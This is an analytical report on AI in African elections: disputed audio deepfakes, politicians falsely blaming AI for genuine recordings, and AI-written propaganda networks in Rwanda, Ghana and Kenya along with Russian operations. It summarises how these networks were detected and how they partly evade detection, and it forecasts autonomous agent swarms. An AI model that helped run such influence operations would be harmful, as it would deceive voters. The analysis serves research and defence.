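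Another recording supposedly caught Mahama plotting with an election official to rig the vote in the Ashanti region, the governing party's stronghold. Asante (2024), in *Viral Mahama election rigging audio false*, refuted it without any detection tool. The "official" accepts the title of Leading Returning Officer, a post that does not exist in Ghana's Electoral Commission. He also says that nine are done and seven are left, a total of 16, but the region has about three times as many constituencies. Such checks work in any language and on any quality of audio, but they can't show how someone made the recording.

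*Countering electoral disinformation* (Asante, 2025), a later review, counted about three supposed secret recordings of the two main candidates in the days before the vote, but gave no figures on how many people heard them. Mahama also had to reject a purported tape linking him to a stone-throwing attack on the convoy of the Asantehene, the Ashanti king (Pulse Ghana, *I did not sponsor attack on Asantehene's convoy*, 2024). Because forged recordings of him were circulating that same week, his denial was easy to believe, and would have been nearly as easy to believe if the tape had been real.

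Nigeria had seen the same tactic almost two years earlier. On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential vote, a recording spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which Atiku Abubakar, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa and his campaign director Aminu Tambuwal seem to be planning to rig the election. Allen and Nehring call it a video, perhaps because people posted the audio as a video file. Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, found that supporters of rival parties were sharing it and that thousands of people seemed to have heard it.

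Nigerian sources agree that the Atiku recording is a fake but disagree about how it was made. According to Shibayan, the maker cut up old speeches and joined the pieces. The conversation is incoherent, with odd pauses and changes in background noise, and none of the three men's voices says the word "rig". CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* likewise describes the recording as a compilation of existing audio files. Leadership (2023), a Nigerian newspaper, instead quotes a technology expert who believed that the voices were AI clones.

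The pauses and changing noise fit splicing, but the sentences fit cloning better because the speakers answer one another directly. Tambuwal addresses Atiku by his traditional title, and Atiku suggests finding "any technology that will be used to make sure I emerge". A forger would be lucky to find those words in old speeches. Shibayan could have settled the question by identifying the speeches, but does not. If the maker used splicing, the best-known audio "deepfake" of the 2023 election was a cheapfake made without AI.

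The timing gave Atiku's team less than a day to respond. On the day the recording appeared, his aide Phrank Shaibu called it manipulated and described it as the kind of propaganda he had warned about, TheCable's *‘Height of desperation’* reports. Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian fact-checker, told the Institute for Security and Technology that the audio had some impact on people's perceptions, judging by how widely it spread. However, its spread shows only that people were exposed to it.

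After the vote, a longer forgery used the voice of former president Olusegun Obasanjo to reject the result and ask the entertainer Charly Boy and former governor Donald Duke to rally Nigerians against Bola Tinubu. TheCable's *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians* gives the best reach figures for any of these recordings. One post had more than 550,800 views, but people had played the audio about 111,800 times, so treating views as the audience overstates it about fivefold.

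TheCable also used a more careful method than a deepfake detector, comparing the viral clip with eight genuine Obasanjo speeches. It converted each recording into a numerical description of the voice, known as an embedding, and measured how similar the clip was to each speech. TheCable reports that the clip fell below the 80% similarity threshold in every comparison. Using several speeches reduces the effect of any unusual one. A low score is reasonable evidence against a recording's authenticity, although a bad phone line could also lower the score of a genuine call.

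In South Africa, a 2024 recording in isiZulu attributed to Bheki Mtolo, the ANC's secretary in KwaZulu-Natal, was an impersonation, but there is no proof that AI was involved. Using a human mimic was probably easier at the time, because the popular cloning services worked much better in English than in isiZulu. A detector trained to find synthetic speech would not be expected to flag a human impersonator, such as a radio comedian.

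### The call attributed to Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo

On 1 April 2023, five weeks after Nigeria's presidential election, the online newspaper Peoples Gazette published what it presented as a phone call between Peter Obi, who had finished third, and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of one of the country's largest churches. The caller addresses the bishop as "Daddy", asks him to speak to Christians in the south-west and in Kwara State, and calls the election "a religious war". Obi had campaigned as a candidate for Nigerians of every faith. The recording appeared too late to affect the vote, but it could still damage Obi, who was challenging the result in court.

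Obi's campaign gave conflicting accounts of the recording. The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that one spokesman, Kenneth Okonkwo, described the audio as "a private conversation" and argued that critics had taken the religious remark out of context. Another, Ndi Kato, called the recording doctored. The head of the media office, Diran Onifade, then called it a deepfake that the governing party was spreading to stir up religious tension. Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anybody or spoken on a politician's behalf, which leaves open whether Obi phoned him.

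The news service PRNigeria (2023) came closest to a forensic verdict, judging the call "to a very large extent, FACTUAL" on four grounds. Voice-comparison software found a 93% match for Obi and an 84% match for Oyedepo. Deepware found no sign of AI. Three experts, one each from an intelligence service, a forensic agency and a private consultancy, separately confirmed the voices. PRNigeria also verified details in the conversation. For example, the caller says he is in Onitsha, and Obi had tweeted on 23 February that he had just arrived there.

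These grounds are weaker than they look. A good voice clone would also get a high similarity score, so the score can't rule out a forgery. A forger could have read the tweet. The experts are unnamed and published no method, so other specialists can't check their work.

Deepware's result is weak evidence. The scanner was built mainly for deepfake videos, and the ICIR, which also found no alteration with it, warned that its effectiveness was in question. FIJ, a Nigerian investigative outlet, also tried it, according to National Daily. Because all three organisations used the same doubtful tool, their checks amount to one test. Deepware had also rated the Atiku recording 97% fake in CDD Fact Check's test. If Shibayan is right that the Atiku audio was real speech cut into pieces, the detector was reacting to something other than a synthetic voice.

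Okonkwo's statement is probably the best evidence that the call took place. He was defending Obi, had nothing to gain by conceding that the conversation was real, and discussed its content in detail. But he may have reacted to the news without asking Obi first. An interception can begin while the phone is ringing, so the argument that the recording must be fake because it starts before Oyedepo picks up is weak. The call seems more likely genuine than not, though the recording may have been cut. No independent laboratory has published an analysis of an original file.

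A court case could have tested whether the recording was authentic, but Obi's camp threatened to sue Peoples Gazette and never did. Peoples Gazette (2025), itself a party to the dispute, reported that his ally Tanko Yunusa argued that "choosing not to waste years in court does not equate to guilt". Obi is running again in early 2027, and the recording's authenticity is still unresolved for voters.

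### Mauritius in 2024

In Mauritius, those in power blamed AI for recordings that appear to have been genuine. In mid-October 2024, about four weeks before the general election, an anonymous account called Missie Moustass ("Mr Moustache") began posting intercepted phone calls. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the person behind it claimed to be "a simple civil servant who can no longer stay silent". The calls involved politicians, senior police officers, journalists and foreign diplomats. In one, a senior officer allegedly asked a doctor to alter a report on a death in police custody, and the authorities opened a judicial investigation into that death.

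Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, knew of about 20 recorded conversations by 1 November, according to Business Day's *Mauritius halts social media till after poll due to wiretapping scandal* (2024). Africa Is Country's *The mustache that swung an election* (2025) puts the total at 107 recordings, which exposed alleged collusion and nepotism in the governing party, the Militant Socialist Movement (MSM). The higher number may include clips posted later or several clips from the same call.

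Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth and the police responded that someone had manipulated the calls with AI. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy, reports their claim as a stronger one, that the recordings were AI-generated. The weaker claim is harder to disprove, because a person who remembers a call can refute the claim that it never happened but will struggle to prove that nobody changed a few words. Journalists told Reporters Without Borders that the calls were genuine, and they were well placed to judge because the leaks included conversations of five well-known journalists.

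On the evening of 31 October, the government directed the communications regulator to have all internet providers suspend social media until 11 November, the day after the vote. The order, quoted in ABC News' *Mauritius suspends access to social media ahead of parliamentary elections* (2024), cited "illegal postings" that threatened national security and public safety. That reason fits poorly with the claim that the calls were forged. Fake calls can cause unrest, but real intercepted calls with diplomats are a much more obvious threat to national security.

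Reuters reported that the opposition called the social media block a ruse (Anganan, 2024), and civil society groups also protested. Network tests by OONI (2024), a project that measures internet censorship, confirmed that several platforms were inaccessible and that access returned the next day. The Internet Society (2024) also reports that the block lasted one day, and describes it as the first time the Mauritian government had blocked an online service.

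Mauritians voted on 10 November. The opposition Alliance du Changement won all 60 seats on the main island with about 63% of the vote, against about 27% for Jugnauth's alliance. African observers described the election period as peaceful and transparent.

Evidence that the calls were real has grown since then, though most of it comes from police who now answer to Jugnauth's opponents. *MISIE MOUSTAS LEAKS*, an October 2026 report in the newspaper Le Mauricien, cites sources who say investigators played or showed citizens some of their own past communications. The citizens recognised them and had not known anyone was listening. Investigators reportedly found no court authorisation for the interceptions. Three days earlier, Le Mauricien had reported that police were examining several purchases by the security division of the prime minister's office, including a 2017 order linked to the Verint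 surveillance system.

The police questioned Jugnauth on 20 October 2026 and showed him documents bearing his signature about the interception equipment, according to allAfrica's *Face à des documents signés de sa main, Pravind Jugnauth reste muet* (2026). He exercised his right to silence, and his lawyer complained of political manipulation. The public prosecutor will decide whether to charge him. This evidence supports the existence of a wiretapping system and of intercepted calls, but it does not prove that every clip Missie Moustass posted was complete and unedited.

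In August 2026, a magistrate refused to permanently end a prosecution against the politician Adrien Duval. His lawyers had offered the leaked recordings as proof that someone had manipulated the investigation. The defence's witnesses could not establish where the recordings came from, whether they were intact or whose voices they contained, and one had transcribed them from a YouTube link. Mauritius Times' *Moustass Leaks* (2026) stresses that the ruling neither authenticated the recordings nor declared them false. Its commentator warns that without an authoritative finding, people may treat serious allegations as established, while those accused can dismiss everything, including any parts that are true.

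The leaks as a whole are best described as genuine, because the journalists confirmed them and the witnesses recognised them, but this is not a judicial finding. No published evidence supports the claim that AI produced or altered them.

### Did the denial decide the Mauritian election?

Allen and Nehring argue that the denial backfired and decided the election. Part of this is plausible. By blaming AI and then shutting down social media within days, the government could easily have convinced wavering voters that it had something to hide. Most adults in Mauritius get news online, so the leaks, the denial and the block would all have reached a large audience quickly.

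To say that the denial decided the election is a much larger claim, and the size of the defeat makes it harder to support. Jugnauth's alliance lost by about 35 percentage points, so the denial would have had to move more than one voter in six directly from him to the opposition. Few campaign events shift that many votes, and a statement about how someone made a recording is even less likely to.

The leaks themselves are a more plausible cause of the result than the denial. A voter who heard a senior officer apparently ask a doctor to alter a report on a death in custody had a reason to be angry, whatever the prime minister said afterwards. An article in Africa Is a Country credits the leaks and the memes around them with exposing corruption and mobilising young people, and its title attributes the result to the moustache, not the denial. This account has the same weakness as Allen and Nehring's,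 because both infer a cause mainly from the order of events.

Voters also had older complaints. According to FOTBOT's *Social media blackout in Mauritius following Chagos handover leaks*, a campaign group's page, opponents had accused Jugnauth of bribery in the 2019 election, although the country's final court of appeal dismissed the case. In October 2026 Jugnauth criticised his successors for not meeting the expectations they had raised by promising cheaper petrol and electricity, which suggests that the cost of living had been a strong theme of the campaign that beat him.

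Separating the effects of the leaks, the denial and the block would require polls from before the first leak, after the denial and after the block. Published polling in Mauritius was too sparse for that, or for a useful comparison with the result. All three events also affected the whole country within a few weeks, so no group of voters experienced one without the others. The evidence supports only the conclusion that blaming AI did not save the government. Whether it reduced Jugnauth's vote is unknown, but he would very probably have lost anyway.

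### The deepfake defence in Nigeria's new campaign

The failure in Mauritius has not deterred other politicians. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development in Abuja, told Deutsche Welle in November 2026 that a Nigerian lawmaker had recently made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed that clips of them were manipulated. The report, carried by allAfrica, does not name the lawmaker or describe any test of the clips. Babatunde thinks the loss of trust in authentic information is more dangerous than belief in fakes.

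A more prominent case followed within days. Videos showed crowds at events associated with President Tinubu chanting "Ba ma yi, ba ma so", a Hausa rejection slogan. On 28 November Ibrahim Kabir Masari, his special adviser on political matters, told the broadcaster DCL Hausa that AI had generated the footage. When the interviewer asked whether the people in the clips were real, Masari said they were not, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). He offered no evidence, saying only that AI can fabricate such scenes.

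Masari may be right about some of the videos. DUBAWA's staff have found parties using AI to inflate their own crowds, and AI can generate a hostile crowd just as easily. Someone could also add chanting to real footage without AI. But a rally is much easier to check than a private phone call, because hundreds of people were there and many had phones. Several recordings of the same chant from different angles would be strong evidence that it happened. Until someone gathers them, Masari's statement is unproven and can't count as a confirmed deepfake defence.

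It is difficult to measure how often false denials work, because when one persuades everyone, journalists and researchers classify the recording as fake or disputed. The known cases, such as Mauritius, are therefore mostly ones where the denial failed. If the Obi call is real, his campaign's denial has partly succeeded for more than three years, and it would not appear in any count of deepfake defences.

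Experiments can measure the effect of false denials because the researchers know which scandals are real. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults on the liar's dividend, the support politicians gain by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. False denials raised support when participants had only read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video. Audio may fall in between, since listeners hear the voice but can't see who is speaking. The results may not carry over to Nigeria or Mauritius, where parties, media and trust in officials differ from those in the United States. There seems to be no comparable experiment from an African election.

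*Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the police claim to have tools that can spot deepfakes with 99% accuracy. Even if that figure holds for Nigerian languages and compressed WhatsApp audio, which is doubtful, the tools would still make many errors. Suppose the police scan 10,000 political clips, of which 100 are synthetic, and the tool is right 99% of the time for both kinds. It would catch 99 of the fakes but also flag 99 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so half of the flagged clips would be genuine. A politician who wanted to disown one of those genuine recordings could then cite an official finding that it was fake.

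## Networks of accounts that posted AI-written propaganda

Unlike a forged recording, a short post praising a president has no victim who can deny it, and on its own it looks like something a real supporter might write. Researchers therefore study accounts in groups. A coordinated network is a group of accounts that someone runs together while each poses as an independent person. African politics had many such networks before ChatGPT, and *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) examines how these accounts, often for hire, shape elections. In 2024 researchers caught networks using AI to write posts supporting President Kagame in Rwanda and Vice-President Bawumia in Ghana.

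### How researchers find the networks

Researchers identified most earlier propaganda networks by their identical wording, known as "copy-pasta", according to *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), an article in The Conversation by Morgan Wack, a political scientist at Clemson University. Operators gave the same text to many accounts, and a simple search could find the copies. With a chatbot, an operator can generate dozens of versions of a message and give each account its own. *PromptPasta* (2025), a study by the security firm Alethea of at least 400 X accounts that promoted positions of the second Trump administration, describes such variations as harder to detect than identical copies.

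But there are only so many ways to phrase one short idea. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) notes that the more versions an operator generates, the more likely they are to resemble one another. Wack told Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, that nearly every post in the Rwandan case consisted of one or two sentences followed by a hashtag.

A human writer with a list of talking points could produce similar posts, so the operators' mistakes are stronger evidence that they used AI. Some Rwandan accounts published the instructions they had given ChatGPT along with its answer. Others left a number at the start of a post, which suggests they had copied it from a numbered list.

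Accounts in a network may post at fixed intervals, date from the same month, use stolen photographs or get most of their likes from each other. These patterns show coordination, but not whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. The campaign group Global Witness found 40 accounts, all created in February 2025, that posted similar replies opposing American sanctions on a mining billionaire in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The replies that allAfrica (2025) quoted read like rewordings of one message, but a person could write 40 such replies in an afternoon.

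Detection software estimates whether AI wrote a text, but not whether the account belongs to a coordinated network. A genuine supporter may well ask ChatGPT to polish a post in a second or third language. Researchers therefore need evidence of both AI writing and coordination, and even then they tend to hedge. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) used the coordination of the messages and the structure of the text to study a network that probably originated in China, and concluded that an AI model was "very likely" involved.

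The strongest evidence comes from AI companies' records. Staff can see which user asked for which posts, then search social media for the same words. This lets them link a particular ChatGPT user to particular accounts on X, which no outside researcher can do. However, the records cover only the company's own products, and outsiders have to take the findings on trust. Companies also often need a tip before they look. OpenAI's lead in Rwanda came from Clemson, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) acknowledges that the company's investigations benefit greatly from the work of others.

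### Rwanda, 2024

On 28 May 2024, seven weeks before Rwanda's presidential election, Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based network of investigative journalists, began publishing "Rwanda Classified" with several news outlets. The project examined, among other things, the suspicious death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali. Large numbers of posts attacking the investigation soon appeared on X. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub linked 464 of the accounts to one network and found that they posted 44% of all tweets with the hashtag #RwandaClassified in the days after publication.

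*Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) presented the findings in June. Many of the accounts had been active since January, and together they had posted more than 650,000 messages. That averages about 1,400 messages per account, or roughly eight a day, but posting was very uneven, and OpenAI saw some accounts post hundreds of tweets an hour.

Most of this material concerned the conflict in eastern Congo rather than the election. VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), which summarises the Clemson study, puts the share at 52%. The United Nations and the United States accuse Rwanda of backing the M23 rebels in that conflict. Another 16% of the content attacked Kagame's critics, and the rest praised Rwanda's achievements under him. The most common hashtag, #DisarmFDLR, appeared in over 145,000 posts, more than a fifth of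 the total. The FDLR is an armed group in Congo founded by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. Seven of the twenty most frequent hashtags accused the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, of complicity or worse. According to Africa Confidential, the intended audience was people in the region and in Europe as well as Rwandans.

The Clemson study came out on 20 June, two days before Kagame's party held its campaign kick-off rally. Its figure of 650,000 therefore covers the months before the campaign, although reports on AI in the Rwandan election often cite it. Wack reported in July that several accounts had since switched to election hashtags such as #ToraKagame2024 ("tora" means "vote").

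It is also unclear how many of the posts AI wrote. VOA's summary implies that AI was behind all 650,000, but Wack's own article says only that the network produced that many messages and that ChatGPT was one of its tools. The network also posted AI-generated images, and Clemson found dozens of identical posts that different accounts had published almost simultaneously, which is ordinary copying. OpenAI describes the volume it investigated as "at least in the thousands of tweets", and nobody has published a figure between that and 650,000.

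OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Rwanda and had links to individuals there. Their users had generated batches of short comments about the benefits that Kagame's party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, had brought Rwanda. Most of the comments were in English, many others were in French and Kinyarwanda, and they usually carried one of a few hashtags, such as #RPFOnTop. After the first bans, new accounts began generating similar content, and OpenAI banned those too.

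None of the posts that OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and many had none, though some people may have read them without responding. The operators probably also wanted to make their hashtags trend. If enough accounts use a hashtag, X lists it as a trend and shows it to people who follow none of those accounts. OpenAI identified moments when one of the promoted hashtags was among the top ten trends in Rwanda, but many other users had posted the same hashtags, so the network was not solely responsible.

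Wack told Hervada that the campaign against #RwandaClassified was apparently also meant to discredit the investigation and bury it, so that anyone searching for it would have to dig through hundreds of hostile posts. This aim doesn't depend on likes. The 44% figure is decent evidence that the network buried the investigation on X for a few days, but it doesn't show that readers trusted the journalists any less.

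The network did not need to win votes for Kagame, who took about 99% after opponents were barred from standing. Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence of the president's popularity, which seems a more realistic purpose than persuasion. No one has proven who ran the accounts. Their messages matched the government's positions, but neither Clemson's published figures nor OpenAI's case study identifies an official who ordered them.

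The network kept operating after OpenAI's bans. Forbidden Stories found that it posted more than before when M23 fighters seized the Congolese city of Goma in early 2025, and that it had begun using hashtags such as #SanctionDRC. On 5 February, an account named Amahoro66, which Clemson had already identified in 2024, posted 40 tweets on the subject in 11 minutes. Its profile picture was a photograph of an Algerian actress with the face altered. Some of the network's posts still began with a stray list number. Another account from the 2024 list published images of South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, sitting on a pile of minerals. OpenAI's bans apply only to its own products, and the account's operator had made these images with Grok, the AI tool built into X.

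### Ghana, 2024

On 12 November 2024, less than four weeks before Ghana's election, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, exposed 171 fake accounts on X. Its report, *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024), describes them as using ChatGPT to spam the platform with praise for the governing New Patriotic Party (NPP) and abuse of its rival. The accounts had names such as "Glenn Washington", "Patriot" and "Netflix Series&Movies", and their profile photographs looked AI-made.

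Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) gives the fullest description of such a network, 171 accounts that seemed to have been active since February. They often posted ten or more times a day, at regular intervals, mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Ghanaian time. A typical post praised Bawumia's "commitment to transforming Ghana". Others called John Mahama a liar or a drunkard, under hashtags such as #DrunkmaniMahama.

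The evidence of AI use is weaker here than in Clemson's case. NewsGuard ran posts from the 171 accounts through a detector made by Pangram Labs, which rated it "highly likely" that ChatGPT had written the content for all of them. Posts this short give a detector little text to analyze, and nobody reported leftover instructions like those found in Rwanda. The detector is still probably right, because its result was the same for every account and the accounts' timing independently suggests automation.

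The accounts' likes and reposts came mostly from each other. Dimitris Dimitriadis, NewsGuard's research director, told Rest of World that the accounts had introduced nothing new, since every hashtag and talking point they used was already popular. He said their impact was "inherently difficult" to assess because thousands of other accounts promote the same hashtags every day. X had acted against only four of the 171 accounts when Rest of World published its article.

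The second Ghanaian operation became public in February 2025, when OpenAI published *Covert influence operation* (2025). The operation centred on a website for a supposed youth initiative, "Empowering Ghana", with branded accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp. The site covered only Ghana but listed a street address in Australia and a phone number that seemed to be invalid. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles and posts in English that supported Bawumia and criticised Mahama. OpenAI linked the activity to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana, but did not identify a client.

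The operators also used ChatGPT to make their posts look popular. They would request 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post all 30 from a single account under one of Empowering Ghana's posts. Many of the Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all pro-Bawumia. OpenAI, which could match the comments to its own records, estimated that most of those posts had received zero to two genuine comments.

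The Instagram account's follower count of roughly 900,000 was probably inflated as well. According to Instagram's data, 54% of the followers, about half a million accounts, also followed the same account about Australian legislation, an unlikely shared interest for young Ghanaians. The X account had 1,535 followers and the YouTube channel just over 1,500, and these counts are probably closer to the real audience. A journalist or donor who looked only at Instagram would have mistaken Empowering Ghana for one of the country's largest youth movements.

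OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the election, but the website and its social media pages kept publishing until 8 December, the day after the vote. The operators may have used material they had already prepared, written the last posts themselves or switched to another AI tool.

No source links the two Ghanaian operations, though a connection is possible. Both used ChatGPT to support the same candidate in the same months, and NewsGuard shared its findings with OpenAI. But OpenAI's description of Empowering Ghana doesn't mention the 171 accounts, and NewsGuard did not name DigitSol. The methods also differed, as the 171 accounts spread hashtags all day on X, while Empowering Ghana built a brand on six platforms and filled its own comment sections. The evidence doesn't justify combining the two operations or attributing the 171 accounts to DigitSol.

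A third pro-Bawumia network on X apparently relied on people. In Fact-Check Ghana's *Inside the Hashtag Cold Wars* (2024), members of the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition traced hashtags such as #IncompetentMahama to an account named Kwaku Brown. A circle of other accounts repeated its posts. This network spread specific falsehoods, such as the claim that Mahama had sold hotels in Dubai to a former minister. By contrast, the known posts of the 171 AI accounts were mostly generic praise and insults, which contain nothing for fact-checkers to refute and give voters little reason to change sides.

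Bawumia's defeat proves nothing about the effect of any of these networks, because he might have lost by more without them.

### Operations exposed in 2025 and 2026

The networks that investigators have exposed since then are a domestic one in Kenya and several Russian ones that covered many African countries.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described an operation in Kenya, which holds a general election in 2027. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a single operator asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags. Some tweets claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart and targeted the former president Uhuru Kenyatta and the former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua. Others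 praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices.

The same person used the same method to advertise Kenyan retail brands, which suggests a marketer selling political posts on the side. Anthropic found no evidence linking the operation to the government. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes an earlier network of X accounts that attacked the 2024 protests against a finance bill, partly by posting images, probably made with AI, of protesters carrying Russian flags. A marketing firm that employs influencers also appeared to be involved in that network.

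Anthropic concluded that the 2026 posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, "failing to reach or influence any real people". The quoted claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because some of the influencers' followers are presumably real.

*Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a campaign apparently run by a Russian marketing company. It praised Russia's role in Africa, mainly in French, and criticised France and the United States. Its staff pasted long Russian texts into ChatGPT, had it turn them into video scripts, and then had the scripts translated. An AI-generated newsreader read some of these scripts on YouTube and TikTok, but OpenAI could not tell which company's tool had produced the newsreader. The main X account had 172 followers. The YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views per video, and OpenAI saw no sign that people had shared the videos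 more widely.

OpenAI initially rated the reach of Stop News more highly in 2024 because several British websites appeared to be its partners. It lowered the rating after the French government agency VIGINUM and independent researchers found that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert articles into those sites without the owners' knowledge. Such impact ratings are judgements based on publicly visible evidence, which operators have an incentive to fake.

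One Russian operation, which OpenAI named "No Bell", did get its articles into real newspapers. It used ChatGPT to write long commentaries on African politics, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Many appeared on African news sites under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles, including at least one in South Africa's Sunday Independent.

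The operation gained much less from social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that Meta, which gave OpenAI the original lead, removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages. It also reports that Microsoft's news portal MSN republished some of the articles.

OpenAI also banned users with links to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of them asked ChatGPT to edit what looked like a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events as well as online work. The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and drafted options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming street protests. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity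 on the ground that matched these plans, which may never have got beyond a sales pitch.

### What AI changed and what it did not

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In category 1, the posts stay on one platform. In category 2, they appear on several platforms but don't spread among real people. In category 3, they reach several communities on several platforms, and an operation enters category 4 when mainstream media carry its material.

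| Operation | Evidence of reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Kagame network, 2024 | Single-digit replies, likes or shares at most; hashtags sometimes in X's top ten in Rwanda | No rating published |
| 171 accounts in Ghana, 2024 | Likes and reposts mostly from within the network | No rating published |
| Empowering Ghana, 2024 | Probably 0 to 2 genuine comments on most Instagram posts | 2 |
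| Stop News, 2025 | 87 to 63,300 views per TikTok video | 2 |
| No Bell, 2026 | 53 articles under the Godsin byline | 4 (low end) |
| Rybar-linked accounts, 2026 | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | 3 (top end) |
| Kenyan operator, 2026 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |

*The years are those of the activity in Rwanda and Ghana, and of the companies' reports for the rest.*

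AI most clearly helped the operators by saving labour. One person in Kenya could order 50 differently worded tweets at once, and Russian staff could publish in French without writing it well. A caption in one Stop News video contained a grammatical error that was absent from ChatGPT's translation, so nobody with good French seems to have checked it. Wack argues that producing as much without AI would take more people, time and money. That is very plausible, but none of these investigations measured the difference. Flooding X to make a hashtag trend also predates ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes reports of it from at least 2017.

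Writing is also a small part of an influence campaign. The Rybar proposals listed local agents, events, paid articles and a network of amplifiers, and a chatbot can't supply any of those.

The Rybar case clearly shows that AI does not provide an audience. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This is not a controlled experiment, since the tweets differed in wording, but the number of followers is the obvious explanation for the difference in views.

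"Godsin" gained credibility and reached newspaper readers because editors published the articles without checking who the author was. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, an August 2026 study with the African data journalism organisation Code for Africa, identifies 44 Russian-linked ghost reporters and fake experts in African news outlets since 2021, so the practice began before ChatGPT was released. AI makes the articles cheaper to produce, and may matter more as editors run short of time and money.

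A major limitation of these findings is that they cover only operations that got caught. Wack calls the Rwandan operators sloppy and probably inexperienced. A careful network that deletes its prompts, posts irregularly and runs an AI model on its own computers would leave no records at an AI company and few traces on X. The known cases are therefore good evidence that AI text doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence that no AI network has found one.

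### Forecasts of autonomous swarms

By 2026, observers were worried about "swarms", which would go well beyond the networks above. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), the most careful treatment of the subject for Africa, defines a swarm as several AI agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common aim with some independence from their operators. A large volume of AI text doesn't meet this definition, and neither do fake accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule.

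They divide the possibilities into four levels. On the first, people use AI to write, translate or reword messages. The second adds many fake personas with distinct identities, which people still direct. On the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. On the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Kenyan operator, Empowering Ghana and most of what OpenAI saw in Rwanda fit the first level. The 171 Ghanaian accounts come closer to the second, although one persona's name, "Netflix Series&Movies", is unconvincing for a Ghanaian voter, and none of these cases reaches the third.

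Schroeder and colleagues agree that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Their evidence covers only parts of such operations. Small AI models on ordinary computers can generate short political messages in the voice of a chosen persona, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign. One state-backed operation published more articles when it switched to AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

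The remaining claims are forecasts that swarms could join online communities, learn which accounts matter, argue with critics and build trust over months by sounding like fellow members of an ethnic or religious group. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because someone has to provide local knowledge and established accounts. This seems likely, since the Kenyan case already combined AI text with local influencers.

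Low internet use may not limit the reach of online propaganda, because the connected minority includes journalists, politicians and teachers, who may mistake a manufactured consensus on X for public opinion and repeat it on the radio. The trending hashtags in Rwanda could have this effect. However, none of the investigations of the Rwandan, Ghanaian or Kenyan networks documents a journalist or broadcaster who picked up their posts, and OpenAI looked for mainstream coverage of Empowering Ghana and found none.

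Their two case studies, Mali and Ethiopia, mainly describe conditions that a swarm could exploit, such as armed conflict, harassed journalists and polarised social media. AI is already used in Mali, though in a war and not an election. In September 2026 the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, published a study of propaganda by the warring sides. According to the summary in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), jihadists were experimenting with fairly basic AI material, separatist networks were inventing online characters, and Russia's Africa Corps was using the technology on a far more sophisticated scale. The separatists' characters would belong on the second level if they keep distinct identities.

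## How much of the recorded false content was made with AI

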